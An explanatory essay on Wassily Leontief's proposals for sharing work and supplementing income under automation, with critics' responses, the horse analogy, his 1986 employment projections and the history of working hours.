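# Wassily Leontief's proposals for sharing work and income under automation

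## What Leontief proposed and the economy he was writing for

Wassily Leontief (1906–1999) was an American economist who argued, between 1979 and the mid-1980s, that computers would shrink the role of human labor in production. He wanted governments to respond by both shortening each person's working time, to spread the remaining work over more people, and supplementing wages with income from outside the labor market.

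Leontief had won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1973 for input-output analysis, a method of tracing what each industry buys from every other. The method uses a table in which each row lists one industry's sales to all the others and each column lists one industry's purchases, as Leontief explained in *Why Economics Needs Input-Output Analysis* (1985), an interview with the economics magazine Challenge. An economist can use the table to work out how much steel, power or transport goes into a dollar's worth of cars, and so estimate how a change in one industry affects output and jobs in the rest. Leontief's interest in automation went back to his first table, which covered 44 sectors of the American economy in 1919 and 1929 and which he built specifically to explain the effects of technical change.

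Leontief was writing when American inflation had been high for years and unemployment was climbing. The economist Timothy Taylor notes on the blog Conversable Economist that the unemployment rate was above 10% from September 1982 through June 1983. Much of that unemployment was due to recession, which Leontief distinguished from a lasting loss of jobs. But he thought unemployment was also rising from one business cycle to the next, and he attributed part of that rise to machines.

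Technological unemployment is the loss of work because machines do what people were paid to do. Leontief, unusually, counted leisure as a form of it. For generations machines had raised real wages (pay adjusted for changes in prices), and families had used part of the gain to work less. He called this "voluntary technological unemployment". In his account, it absorbed the effects of new machinery until the mid-1940s, when the American workweek stopped getting shorter, and after that the danger was involuntary unemployment, meaning joblessness that workers did not choose. His policy aimed to restore the earlier pattern by political means.

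### The texts

Leontief first presented the proposal in testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress in 1979. That autumn, Challenge printed a three-page article based on the testimony, *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), which contains nearly the whole scheme. A longer and better-known version, *The Distribution of Work and Income*, appeared in September 1982 in Scientific American's special issue on the mechanization of work.

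In 1983 Leontief gave the keynote speech at a National Academy of Engineering symposium on technology and employment. The speech contains his fullest list of ways to share work and his clearest statement about pay. It became a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), and the blog Fabius Maximus has since reposted it. Mabry and Sharplin mention the keynote in *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* (1986), a paper critical of worries that technology causes unemployment.

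*Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income* (Leontief, 1983), published in the journal Population and Development Review in September 1983, extended the argument beyond the United States. Leontief wrote that governments in rich countries could choose from measures ranging from unemployment relief to full "income policies" of the Swedish kind. Poorer countries can seldom manage direct transfers of income efficiently, so for them he recommended older methods, such as public works and keeping more workers employed than the job needs.

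### Sharing the work

Work sharing, which Leontief sometimes called "labor sharing", means spreading a reduced amount of work over more people. In 1979 he spoke of cutting the labor day, week and year, "or even labor life". In the 1983 address he was more specific, listing fewer hours, fewer workdays in the week, longer vacations, a lower retirement age, and longer schooling so that young people start work later. He wanted to avoid an economy in which part of the population was fully employed and the rest had no work.

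Schooling and retirement belong on the list because the total supply of labor depends on hours worked over a lifetime. Someone who works from 18 to 65 puts in 47 years. Starting at 22 and stopping at 62 reduces that to 40, a cut of about 15% with no change in the workweek. But while a shorter week leaves everyone with a job and a smaller paycheck, a longer education or an earlier retirement leaves some people with no paycheck for years, so they would need much more support from the income half of the proposal. Leontief did not rank the measures or say how much each should contribute.

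Leontief also considered what people would do with their free time. He said in 1983 that the Puritan work ethic would gradually have to give way to a different attitude toward life, and that schools would have to do more to develop students' taste and ability to enjoy unpaid cultural pursuits. He answered doubts that ordinary people could cope by citing the upper classes of Victorian England, who did not seem to have been demoralized by idleness. The example is slightly odd because those people had large private incomes, but the need for income to support leisure is more or less his point in the second half of the scheme.

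### Supplementing the income

Leontief used "income policy" to mean public transfers that supplement wages, for people who earned nothing or did not earn enough. He was not proposing wage and price controls, which the similar phrase "incomes policy" usually meant in the 1970s. Nor was he proposing a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no test of income and no requirement to work.

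Leontief insisted that none of this was new, since the United States already had such a policy in Social Security, unemployment insurance, Medicare, welfare payments and gradual changes in the structure of taxes. He wanted Congress to redesign and expand this system to reduce the contrast between people with full-time jobs and people without work. He aimed to maintain and then steadily raise the real income of working families while their hours fell. As a precedent, he pointed to the common European practice of paying supplemental benefits to wage earners on less than normal hours. This practice combines the two halves of his proposal, because an employer can cut everybody's hours instead of dismissing some of the staff, and the benefit makes up part of the lost pay.

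In 1982 he was more explicit about where the money would come from. The supplement would be a transfer "from other income shares". Labor's share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits, and most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, so in practice the transfer would come mostly from them. His illustration was a prosperous Iowa farm. Fifty years earlier the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with horses and simple tools, and nearly all its income was in effect wages. By 1982 the farm was fully mechanized and the family worked far less. Its labor, priced at the going hourly rate, might be worth no more than before, but the return on its machinery more than made up the difference. The change was painless because the same family earned both the income from labor and the return on the machinery.

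Taylor objects on Conversable Economist that the farm story leaves out the neighbors who had to leave farming. Agriculture employed 25 to 30% of American workers around 1930 and 2 to 3% by 1982, so for every family that mechanized comfortably, many others left. The objection seems right as history, but the farm still illustrates the goal of a household whose capital income replaces its lost wages. Factory workers don't own the factory's machines, so transfers have to provide the income that ownership gave the farmer. Leontief concluded that workers should receive these transfers, though one could as easily conclude that they should own more capital.

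### The condition on technology

Leontief insisted that policies to distribute work and income fairly should not obstruct technical progress, "even indirectly", a phrase he used in both 1979 and 1982. He therefore rejected giving preference to production methods that use a lot of labor, which some advocates of full employment had suggested. He called that "Luddite medicine", after the English workers who wrecked knitting machines in the early nineteenth century, and thought it would do more harm than the disease.

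Leontief welcomed investment but doubted that it could solve the problem by itself. He roughly estimated that creating one more job took $20,000 of investment in 1979, up from perhaps $10,000 twenty years earlier, and could easily take $50,000 or more in another twenty years. A member of his research team had visited a new copper smelter that cost $450 million to build and needed fewer than fifty workers per shift. Faster investment also brings in labor-saving equipment faster. He thought general wage cuts would not solve the problem either, because they would only delay the adoption of machines.

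### Why he would not restore pay through wages

The obvious way to protect workers on shorter hours is to pay them more per hour. Leontief rejected this twice, for different reasons.

In 1979 Leontief considered raising wages first and letting hours follow. He thought Americans would probably have kept shortening their workweek if real wages had risen even faster than they did after the war. So a government might push wages up until workers again chose to take some of the gain as free time. He said this could once have been considered, but by then the increase would have to be very large. Labor's share of national income would rise so much that productive investment would fall and economic growth would slow unacceptably.

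By 1983 the order was reversed. Hours would come down first, and the question was whether hourly pay should rise to compensate. Leontief's address called such a raise "counterproductive". Employers choose between production methods by comparing their total costs. If an hour of labor becomes more expensive, methods that use fewer hours become more attractive, so firms bring in labor-saving machinery sooner. That reduces the demand for labor again, which calls for another cut in hours and presumably another raise.

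High wages lead to too little investment in the first argument and too many machines in the second. The two are compatible if high wages reduce investment overall while shifting what remains toward equipment that replaces workers, but Leontief did not connect them. He strongly opposed obstructing technology, but he also objected to speeding it up, because he thought the price of labor should reflect costs accurately. Businesses should adopt a machine when it is really cheaper than the labor it replaces, and a wage that also has to serve as social policy distorts the comparison.

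### An invented example

Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each working 40 hours a week at $20 an hour. It pays $80,000 a week for 4,000 hours of work, and each worker earns $800. A machine that costs $10,000 a week to own and run then cuts the hours needed to 3,200, while output and prices stay the same. The firm saves $16,000 a week in wages, pays $10,000 for the machine, and is $6,000 better off.

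Without work sharing, 20 of the 100 workers lose their jobs and the other 80 carry on as before. With work sharing, all 100 keep their jobs, but each works 32 hours a week for $640, a fifth less pay than before. Workers as a group lose $16,000 a week either way, so sharing only changes who bears the loss.

| Per week | Before the machine | Work shared, no compensation | Compensation through wages | Compensation through transfers |
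|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per worker | 40 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Hourly wage | $20 | $20 | $25 | $20 |
| Income per worker | $800 | $640 | $800 | $800 |
| Firm's wage bill | $80,000 | $64,000 | $80,000 | $64,000 |
| Cost of the machine | none | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Firm's total cost | $80,000 | $74,000 | $90,000 | $74,000 |
| Public transfers | none | none | none | $16,000 |

To bring everyone back to $800 through wages, the firm has to pay $25 an hour. Its costs rise to $90,000, more than before it had the machine, and every hour that the next machine saves is now worth $25 instead of $20. Suppose that next machine costs $18,000 a week and saves another 800 hours. Those hours are worth $16,000 at the old wage, too little to justify buying the machine, but $20,000 at the new one, so the firm buys it. Leontief warned that raising wages would speed up automation in this way.

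Transfers avoid that problem because the firm still pays $20 for an hour of work. But they cost $160 for each of 100 workers, or $16,000 a week, and the firm's added profit is only $6,000. Taxing away all of that profit would leave the government $10,000 short and remove the firm's reason to buy the machine, which would break Leontief's rule about obstruction. A 50% tax would raise $3,000 and leave a $13,000 shortfall.

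The missing $10,000 equals the cost of the machine. That money has become the income of the people who build, finance and maintain it, and the government can tax some of it, but that means taxing other people's wages and profits. The remaining possible source is growth. If the same 3,200 hours produced an extra $10,000 worth of goods a week, that sum and the $6,000 could cover the transfers without reducing anyone else's income, though nothing would be left for the firm's owners. So the machine alone does not pay for full compensation. The 800 hours it frees could have produced something elsewhere, but under work sharing people take them as leisure. Leontief's aim of shorter hours with steadily rising family incomes therefore depends on output per hour growing quickly across the whole economy, or on other groups accepting less.

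### Planning and cooperation

Leontief expected government to do more than send out checks. Three years before his testimony, he had made a general case for planning the American economy. In *National Economic Planning*, Leontief (1976) wrote that a national plan should start from several alternative scenarios, each worked out in detail with input-output tables, and that the public and its representatives would choose among them. He compared this to being invited to dinner at a restaurant, where he would rather choose from the menu than describe his tastes to his host and have the host order for him in advance. An autonomous public body would prepare the scenarios, and politicians would bargain over them. The technical staff would then check that the final plan did not allocate more than the country could produce or leave anything over, which for him included unemployed labor.

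Leontief wanted the government to act at a few strategic points, through credit, tax concessions or direct public investment, and leave the rest to the profit motive rather than have officials run every firm. He compared this to the work of a hydraulic engineer, who places dams and locks to use the natural flow of the water. The later texts on automation do not depend on a full national plan, but they reflect the same way of thinking. When the interviewer from Challenge asked in December 1984 what else Washington could use input-output analysis for, Leontief suggested tracking where new technology creates jobs and where it eliminates them.

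The 1979 article put more weight on cooperation between business and labor. When answering the objection that his measures would be inflationary, Leontief argued that inflation was fundamentally a social problem, and that budget and interest-rate policy would keep failing unless employers and unions worked together daily. In West Germany, workers elected half the board members of large corporations, and unions and employers' organizations negotiated wages nationally. Austria's arrangements were similar, but the government played a larger role in the talks and supplied detailed projections, of the input-output type, for the years ahead. Leontief admitted that the United States had a different history and would need different institutions, but he did not specify them.

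Taylor thinks this conflicts with the condition on technology. New technology often ruins existing firms and the jobs in them, and a government closely allied with established companies and their workers is likely to resist it. Taylor would instead tax high incomes, subsidize low-paid work and spend on public services. The worry about resistance is reasonable, and Leontief's insistence on letting the wage reflect market conditions only partly answers it, because the same partners could still protect old plants in other ways.

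### What he left open

Leontief did not specify tax rates, benefit levels or who would qualify. He did not say how fast the workweek should fall, or whether Congress should shorten it by law or leave it to collective bargaining. In the 1984 interview he mentioned a thirty-hour week, but only to argue that the country would soon produce enough on that schedule to feed everyone. He also spoke of maintaining "family income" without explaining how a benefit tied to one worker's lost hours should apply to a household with two earners or none.

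He came closest to a specific tax proposal in the same interview, while discussing tax reform in general. He suggested replacing the income tax with a sales tax that would fall much more heavily on luxuries than on necessities and would exempt reinvested income. The exemption fits his concern for investment, but it makes the transfers harder to pay for. If the owners in the example put their extra $6,000 toward another machine, his tax would collect nothing from it.

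## Theory and forecasts: why he doubted that markets would adjust

Leontief's proposal is necessary only if workers who lose their jobs to machines will not find other work at decent pay. For two centuries, displaced workers had generally found such work. Leontief accepted that history, but he thought it depended on what the machines of the time could not do. In his view, competition had raised wages in the age of steam but could lower them in the age of computers.

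### From muscle to mind

In the 1983 address that Fabius Maximus reposted, Leontief said that earlier machines had made labor more valuable. Engines took over the physical effort, but people still had to guide them, which took more thought as machinery grew more powerful and complex. Employers competed for people who could do this work, so real wages rose.

Leontief argued that computers take over the guidance too, and that in principle a machine can replace any worker who follows specific instructions. Once employers need people for neither strength nor guidance, competition pushes down wages and labor's share of income. He thought creative imagination was the one thing machines could not replace, but he expected the world to recognize it in relatively few outstanding people.

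He also warned that productivity statistics can hide the change, since rising output per worker does not prove that employers have more use for workers. In 1979 Leontief recalled that thirty years earlier the telephone system had needed several thousand operators to handle a million long-distance calls, whereas now it needed a few dozen. Calls per operator had risen sharply and would become infinite when the last operator left. By the same arithmetic, farm horses became more "productive" as tractors replaced them.

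Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, distinguished between tasks in nearly the same way as Leontief but reached a less gloomy conclusion. They argued that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules, but make people more valuable in problem-solving and complex communication. For workers who do the second kind of task, the computer would resemble the steam engine in making their labor more valuable.

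Some of the evidence on skilled workers was less encouraging. Meade (2000), in *Information Workers in the "New Economy"*, expected computers to raise demand for skilled labor but found the opposite in American data for 1983 to 1996. A 10% increase in information technology was associated with about 1.1% less skilled labor and 0.7% less unskilled labor. But Meade's calculation holds output fixed, so it leaves out any jobs that came from selling more.

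Automation is also no longer largely limited to tasks that follow explicit rules. Language models now write, program and answer customers. In *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht cites experiments in which AI helped support staff resolve 15% more issues per hour and programmers finish a task 55.8% faster. People still did the work in both cases, though the same gains could let an employer get by with fewer of them. *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by Timothy Taylor, discusses the work of Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, who think AI may often be more useful working with people than replacing them. They think the outcome depends partly on which tools companies build.

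### Why another job need not exist

In reply to calls for retraining, Leontief said the theory that a worker who loses a job in one industry must be able to find one in another was as invalid as the same claim about horses. Retraining can prepare someone for a vacancy only if one exists. He liked to point out that the nineteenth-century economist John Stuart Mill had first argued that displaced workers would necessarily find equally good jobs, but later changed his mind.

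Leontief did not expect services to keep making up for the jobs lost to automation. Services expand as families grow richer and spend more of their income on them, and as businesses buy in services they used to perform themselves. Leontief called this a "lateral shift" and thought it was hiding the effect of automation in the employment figures. But the shift has to slow down once services make up 60, 70 or even 90% of output, while automation can continue. He believed computers were already replacing mental work faster in services than in the old heavy industries. He also did not expect investment to fill the gap, because it was creating fewer and fewer jobs per dollar.

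Mabry and Sharplin dispute this part of the argument in a paper on Libertarianism.org, where they deny that the amount of work is limited. They argue that when a machine saves money, either prices fall and customers have money left over, or the remaining workers earn more. In both cases somebody spends the savings on other things, and the industries that make those things hire the displaced workers. Because human wants are unlimited, they say, this can go on forever. If people eventually prefer leisure to more goods, they will choose shorter days, which Leontief called voluntary technological unemployment.

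Leontief told a newsletter in 1983 that people could not eat or wear much more than they already did. Taylor also objects on Conversable Economist that few Americans would accept the health care or information technology of 1982 in exchange for a shorter work week, and that Leontief wrote very little about the industries and jobs that new technology creates. This is a fair criticism of Leontief's texts, but a new product provides jobs only if making it takes people, and unlimited wants do not guarantee that it will.

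In a model by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo, automation makes labor less scarce, which encourages inventors to create new tasks for people, so displacement itself leads to new work. *Robocalypse Now*, a paper on productivity growth and employment, contrasts this with a model by Daniel Susskind in which no such tasks appear and workers inevitably become poorer. That one assumption accounts for the difference in outcome. Leontief treated lower wages as a way to delay machines, whereas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model cheaper labor also changes what people invent. Their result still depends on the new tasks being ones that machines cannot quickly learn.

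Albrecht argues against Leontief using Leontief's own method, input-output analysis, which can trace a cup of coffee back through the barista, the roaster, the trucker and the farmer, and add up all the labor in it. Demand for labor would vanish only if every stage in the supply chain of every product stopped using workers. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy completely, and labor accounts for 30% of the value of the rest. Workers would still receive 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%, of all spending.

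Zero is too demanding a test, however, since even horses did not fall to zero. Albrecht is right that pay can rise while labor's share falls, provided the economy grows enough. But in his extreme case, with the share falling from, say, 60% to 4.5%, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold just to keep total pay unchanged.

He also presents the economist Philip Trammell's argument that spending could keep moving away from human work because AI may keep inventing new kinds of goods that compete with whatever people make. Newer drinks similarly cut original Coca-Cola's share of the soda market from half to less than a fifth. However, Economic Forces cites research attributing over 75% of the long-run shift between sectors to rising incomes, which suggests that richer people want more services. Until recently only people could provide most of those services, so this history does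 not show whether customers wanted the service itself or a person to provide it. In one experiment, being the only owner added 44% to the value of human-made art and 21% to the value of AI-made art. This suggests some taste for human work, but such a taste is more likely to appear in art than in most work.

### Wages and the oat ration

If demand for labor falls, lower wages might still keep everyone employed. Leontief agreed that this could work for a while, just as a farmer could have delayed buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats. But tractors kept improving, and horses need a minimum amount of food. Wages also have a floor, and Leontief thought that people would accept much smaller cuts than horses would.

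Suppose a worker and a machine can each do an hour's work for $10, and the machine gets 10% cheaper every year. If the worker accepts a 30% cut, to $7, the machine will cost the same as the worker again in a little over three years. Another 30% cut at that point, to $4.90, would keep the worker cheaper for the same length of time.

In his 1979 article, Leontief conceded that there would be no technological unemployment if workers accepted lower and lower wages. Mabry and Sharplin also stress this point. They count people as unemployed only if they are willing to work at the market wage but cannot find a job. Their example is an auto worker who earned $22 an hour, including benefits, and could get $12 elsewhere. If he holds out for his old pay, they call him a rent seeker. The "rent" is the extra $10 an hour he received because his union and his industry were shielded from competition. They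 add that high wages also encouraged the car companies to automate. Leontief gave the same reason for not using wages to restore workers' income.

This probably explains why some laid-off auto workers stayed jobless for a long time. But it is not an answer to Leontief, because Mabry and Sharplin's definition would also call a person voluntarily unemployed if the market wage were too low to live on. They expect competition to keep wages well above that level. They concede that very fast technical change could do society more harm than good. They even accept a future in which robots do everything, provided the workweek has time to shrink to zero, but they don't explain who would then pay people.

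### What happened to the horses

Leontief had been using the comparison with horses since 1966, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay that reexamines it. The early part of the history supports his critics. A horse towing a canal boat could move 50 times as much as one pulling a cart. This made transport cheaper, so people shipped more goods, and canals did not put horses out of work as some observers had expected. Railways then wiped out long-distance coaches, cutting daily services between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and freight had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

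The internal combustion engine ended this because it could eventually do nearly everything horses did, including the new jobs. Albrecht puts the American horse population at 27.3 million in 1920, and the number of farm horses and mules at roughly 3 million by 1960. The change was slow enough to look harmless for years. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

Economists often answer the horse comparison with comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do the task at which it is relatively best. The essay uses an example to show why this did not save the horse. In a day, a horse can plow 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer has 3 acres to plow each day and sells any spare capacity as hauling. The tractor alone can plow all 3 acres and haul 20 ton-miles.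 If the horse plows one of the acres, the tractor can haul 30. The horse therefore adds 10 ton-miles by plowing, more than the 5 it could haul itself. But if those 10 ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer does better without it.

The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, so the market did in effect cut the cost of oats, but farmers still replaced their horses. In the discussion below the essay, its author accepts that feed cannot be the whole explanation, since tractors made feed cheaper too. Stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not get cheaper in the same way. This somewhat weakens the comparison between horses and workers, because AI might make a much wider range of human necessities cheaper.

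A more basic difference is that horses cannot drive tractors. *What About The Horses* argues that farmers still earn a good living despite cheap food because machines let each of them produce so much more, and that AI will likewise lead to tools that people can use. The author of the essay on horse history tries to put both possibilities into one model, in which total output is:

A_h × L^α × K_h^(1−α) + A_r × K_r

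The first part is production by people (L) using equipment (K_h), and the second is fully automated production by robots (K_r). A_h and A_r measure how good each technology is, and 1−α is the weight of equipment in human production, traditionally about one third. Investors put their money wherever it earns more, so as robots improve, they stop buying equipment for people, and each worker produces less. In this model, wages hold steady only if A_h grows at 1−α times the rate of A_r. If robots improve by 10% a year, the equipment people use must improve by about 3.3% a year. If it improves by only 2%, wages would fall by about 2% a year.

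The dispute therefore depends on whether machines that replace people improve faster than machines that help them, whether new tasks and spending keep going to people, and whether the cost of living falls faster than wages. Leontief assumed unfavorable answers to the first two questions and hardly discussed the third. His critics mostly assumed that the future would resemble the past. The history of horses shows that a long run of successful adjustment can be followed by a collapse, but it cannot show that people face one.

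The last step in Leontief's argument was political. He thought the market, left alone, would "solve" the problem of surplus workers as it had solved that of surplus horses. If horses had been able to vote, he joked in 1983, Congress would have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. People can vote, so they can choose another solution. In the 1982 article he imagined Adam and Eve returning to a Paradise where everything was produced without work. With no jobs there would be no wages, and everyone would starve until somebody devised a new way to distribute income.

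### What Leontief and Duchin projected

Leontief wanted numbers to go with the theory, so he and his colleague Faye Duchin completed a detailed input-output study in 1984, *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000*, which they published as a book in 1986. It covered robots, computers, computer-controlled machine tools, and electronic equipment for offices and schools. In the model, each new technology changed how much labor and equipment an industry needed. The model also included the workers who would make the new machines.

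They took the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecast of what the country would buy and calculated how many workers it would take to produce it under different assumptions. The first scenario assumed no technical change after 1980. Two others introduced computer-based automation, one slowly and the other quickly. All three required more workers than the country was likely to have. A fourth scenario therefore used the fast-automation technology but reduced total demand until the available workforce could meet it.

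The main result, according to the National Academies panel report *Technology and Employment* (1987), was that computers would cut the labor needed in 2000 by about 8–12%, compared with producing the same output with unchanged technology. This saving does not mean that 8–12% of workers would be unemployed. Spread over twenty years, it equals extra productivity growth of roughly 0.4–0.6% a year. By comparison, Meade puts actual American productivity growth at 1.13% a year between 1973 and 1995, a period economists considered sluggish.

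The effects on particular occupations were much larger. The table compares the fourth scenario with the Bureau's own projections, which used somewhat different employment data.

| Projected change in employment, 1982–1995 | Leontief and Duchin | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +34.0% | +28.1% |
| Professionals | +58.7% | +33.9% |
| Managers | +11.3% | +38.5% |
| Clerical workers | −1.4% | +26.5% |

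The clerical figures depended on Leontief and Duchin's bold assumptions that word processors would save 80% of a typist's time and that 70% of typists would have one by 1990. An office that once needed 100 typists would then need 44 for the same work. Hunt and Hunt, who studied clerical employment in detail, traced the 80% estimate to a short, anonymous article in a trade journal, which was far more optimistic than the other articles that Leontief and Duchin cited. They also objected that word processors create work, since people ask for more drafts when drafts are easier to produce.

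The other serious problem with Leontief and Duchin's model was that it had no way for cheaper production to lower prices and increase sales. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori also noted this in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (1987). In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons list four ways automation can create jobs to offset the ones it removes: higher sales in the same industry, effects on its suppliers and customers, shifts between industries, and higher spending overall. The model traced the links between industries well but largely missed the effect of lower prices.

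Some of their errors made the outlook too optimistic instead. They assumed no technical progress except in computer-based equipment, so they projected that farming, where they expected computers to do little, would need 46% more workers by 1995. The National Academies panel considered this gain very doubtful, and judged the evidence too weak to support the study's negative overall outlook.

Leontief's published conclusion was calmer than his speeches. In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, Leontief and Duchin (1986) concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy managed a smooth transition to the new technology. The speeches and the study conflict less than they seem to, because the speeches described machines improving without limit, while the study covered a few technologies over two decades in which there was plenty of other work to do.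 But the study could not test his central claim, because it did not model wages falling as machines improved, and its fourth scenario assumed full employment from the start. It gave him very little evidence that the economy would run out of jobs, though it did give him evidence that clerks would need to change theirs.

### Unemployment since 1982

In 1982 Leontief wrote that American unemployment was showing a "chronic increase" from each business cycle to the next, a claim that can be checked directly against later figures. It was a reasonable description at the time. Unemployment was 3.8% in 1966 and just under 6% in 1979, both fairly good years, and it passed 10% in 1982.

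The trend then stopped. Taylor, writing in 2016, counted several periods since 1982 with unemployment at or below 5.5%, including parts of the late 1980s, the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. In 2019 the rate reached its lowest level since the 1960s. It rose sharply during the 2020 pandemic but came down again.

Taylor thinks the damage from technology appeared instead as disruption for workers who lost their jobs and as greater wage inequality. Much of this would not show up in the unemployment rate, which counts only people who are looking for work and can stay low while displaced workers take worse jobs or stop looking. Low unemployment is therefore compatible with Leontief's fears about income, but it is harder to reconcile with his case for sharing work, because the United States has not had the steadily worsening shortage of jobs that he expected shorter hours to relieve.

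## Shorter hours: evidence from history, reforms and trials

Leontief wanted to restart the decline in working hours, which had nearly stopped after the mid-1940s. In 1979 he put the American manufacturing week at 67 hours in 1870, 42 hours in the mid-1940s and, after adjusting for longer vacations and more holidays, 41.8 hours in 1977. The 1983 address that Fabius Maximus reposted gives slightly different figures of over 70 hours a century earlier and 42 by the start of the Second World War.

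### The workweek since 1870

Both of his starting figures are probably too high. The economic historian Whaples compares two federal surveys, which put the manufacturing week at 61 and 63 hours in 1870. *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds* (Huberman and Minns, 2005) gives 62 hours for full-time workers outside farming. A week of 67 hours fits about 1840 better, and "over 70" is about ten hours too long for factories in the early 1880s. His later figure of 42 hours is a fair average for the 1940s, when the manufacturing week rose from 37.6 hours in 1940 to 44.2 in 1944, then fell to 39.2 in 1947. The overall fall was therefore still large, but nearer 20 hours than 25.

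Whether the week then stopped shrinking depends on which workers are counted. Men who were not students worked 42.4 hours in 1947 and 41.3 in 1977, which supports Leontief. But the average for all workers fell from 42.7 hours in 1950 to 39.2 in 1988. Women account for much of the difference, since white women's average week fell by 5.5 hours over that period and white men's by only one, and more women were taking jobs. According to time diaries that Whaples cites, men's paid work fell from 51.6 to 44.0 hours a week between 1965 and 1981, while women's rose from 18.9 to 23.9, counting people without jobs as zero. The combined hours of an average man and an average woman therefore fell only from 70.5 to 67.9, so families as a whole gained little free time from paid work.

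The stall has lasted in manufacturing. *Average Weekly Hours of Production and Nonsupervisory Employees, Manufacturing*, a FRED series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stood at 41.6 hours in April 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the October average for all private employees at 34.4 hours, but that figure includes part-time workers.

Europe did not stall in the same way. Huberman and Minns estimate the hours an average worker puts in over a whole year:

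| Annual hours per worker | 1950 | 1973 | 1980 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,853 | 1,878 |
| Germany | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,696 | 1,463 |
| France | 2,045 | 1,849 | 1,696 | 1,443 |

Vacations and holidays explain 45% of the difference in annual hours between Germany and the United States. Between 1980 and 2000, they rose from 29 to 42.5 days a year in Germany and fell from 22 to 20 in the United States. The working week changed less. In *The working week in manufacturing since 1820*, Gilmore finds that it fell from 41 to 38 hours in Western Europe between the 1970s and the 2000s, and stayed at about 40 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

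The German case weakens Leontief's explanation of the stall but supports his proposal. German factories used much the same machines as American ones, so the new technology alone can't have ended the long decline in American hours. And if Germans could go on working less while growing richer, Americans presumably could have too.

Work has also kept shrinking as a share of life. Our World in Data notes that reductions after 1940 came largely through vacations, leave and earlier retirement. Whaples reports an estimate that lifetime work, including chores and commuting, fell from 182,100 hours in 1880 to 122,400 in 1995. Leontief's proposals included shortening the "labor life", which was happening without his policy.

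### Whether workers bought the leisure

Leontief thought workers chose shorter hours because they could afford them, and most economic historians agree. In a survey by Whaples, over 80% of them accepted that economic growth and higher wages were the main reason the manufacturing week fell before the Depression. About two-thirds rejected the idea that unions were the main reason.

The years around the First World War are the best-studied case. Real wages rose by more than 18% between 1914 and 1919, and the manufacturing week fell from about 55 hours to 51. Whaples used data on 274 cities and 118 industries to work out why. The boom that raised wages accounted for about half of the drop in hours. The wartime fall in immigration, which left employers with fewer people willing to work very long hours, accounted for a fifth, and unions for about a seventh. Electrification and new laws also contributed.

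The measured effect of wages on hours is rather small. In cities where wages were 1% higher, hours were 0.05 to 0.13% shorter. Even at the top of that range, doubling everyone's pay would cut a 60-hour week only to about 55 hours. Comparing cities may understate the effect, because a factory sets one schedule for all its workers and customs spread from place to place. Still, higher wages alone probably don't explain the 20-hour fall in the workweek.

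Textbooks attributed shorter hours to union pressure until a 1957 article persuaded economists to treat hours as the worker's own choice, according to the economist John Pencavel, cited in Angry Bear's *Output Optimum and the Roller Coaster of Immiseration*. The newer view fits badly with workplaces where the employer sets the shift. Huberman and Minns argue that political power also mattered, and that wider voting rights helped to shorten hours in Europe before 1913, though their estimate of this effect is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

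The decline in working hours was least voluntary in the 1930s. By 1929 the manufacturing week had already fallen to 48 to 51 hours, depending on the series, so more than half of the decline Leontief described had happened. It then dropped to about 34 hours in 1934 because there was so little work. About half of American employers had cut hours by 1932, and President Hoover's work-sharing commission estimated that voluntary reductions had saved three to five million jobs. In 1933 the Senate voted 53 to 30 for a bill to set a thirty-hour week. Franklin Roosevelt first supported the bill but then backed away, partly because businesses warned of disaster.

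The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 made employers pay time and a half for hours above a weekly threshold, which started at 44 and reached 40 in 1940. The manufacturing average was already below 40 by then, so the Act probably did less to shorten the week than to keep it from lengthening again after the war. Leontief's precedent therefore combines a long period in which workers mostly chose leisure over extra income with a short one, closer to what he was proposing, in which the Depression and legislation imposed shorter hours.

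### Why the decline stopped

In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would need to work only about 15 hours a week by 2030. Spencer explains in *Work time reduction* (2026) that Keynes expected people to turn from consumption to leisure once they had met their "absolute needs". Keynes also expected output per person to grow four- to eightfold. Growth in the United States has been close to the top of that range, but its workers still work far more than 15 hours a week.

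One explanation is that most families did not get the average gain. The real hourly wage of American workers below management rose by over 70% between 1947 and 1973, but by 2013 it was about 5% lower than in 1973. People whose pay isn't rising can't easily give up income to work less. This explanation fits the years after 1973, but Leontief dated the stall in hours to the mid-1940s, and for the next quarter century wages rose quickly while men's hours hardly changed. He thought Americans would have kept cutting their hours if wages had risen even faster, which is hard to believe when such a large raise came with so little extra leisure.

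The cereal company Kellogg's introduced a six-hour day during the Depression, and in 1946, 87% of its women and 71% of its men voted to return to it after the war. By 1957 most departments had chosen eight hours, and the last one switched in 1985. Whaples reports that workers, especially men, said they wanted the money to buy consumer goods and keep up with the neighbors. Management also had a reason to prefer longer shifts, because health insurance costs the same per worker regardless of shift length.

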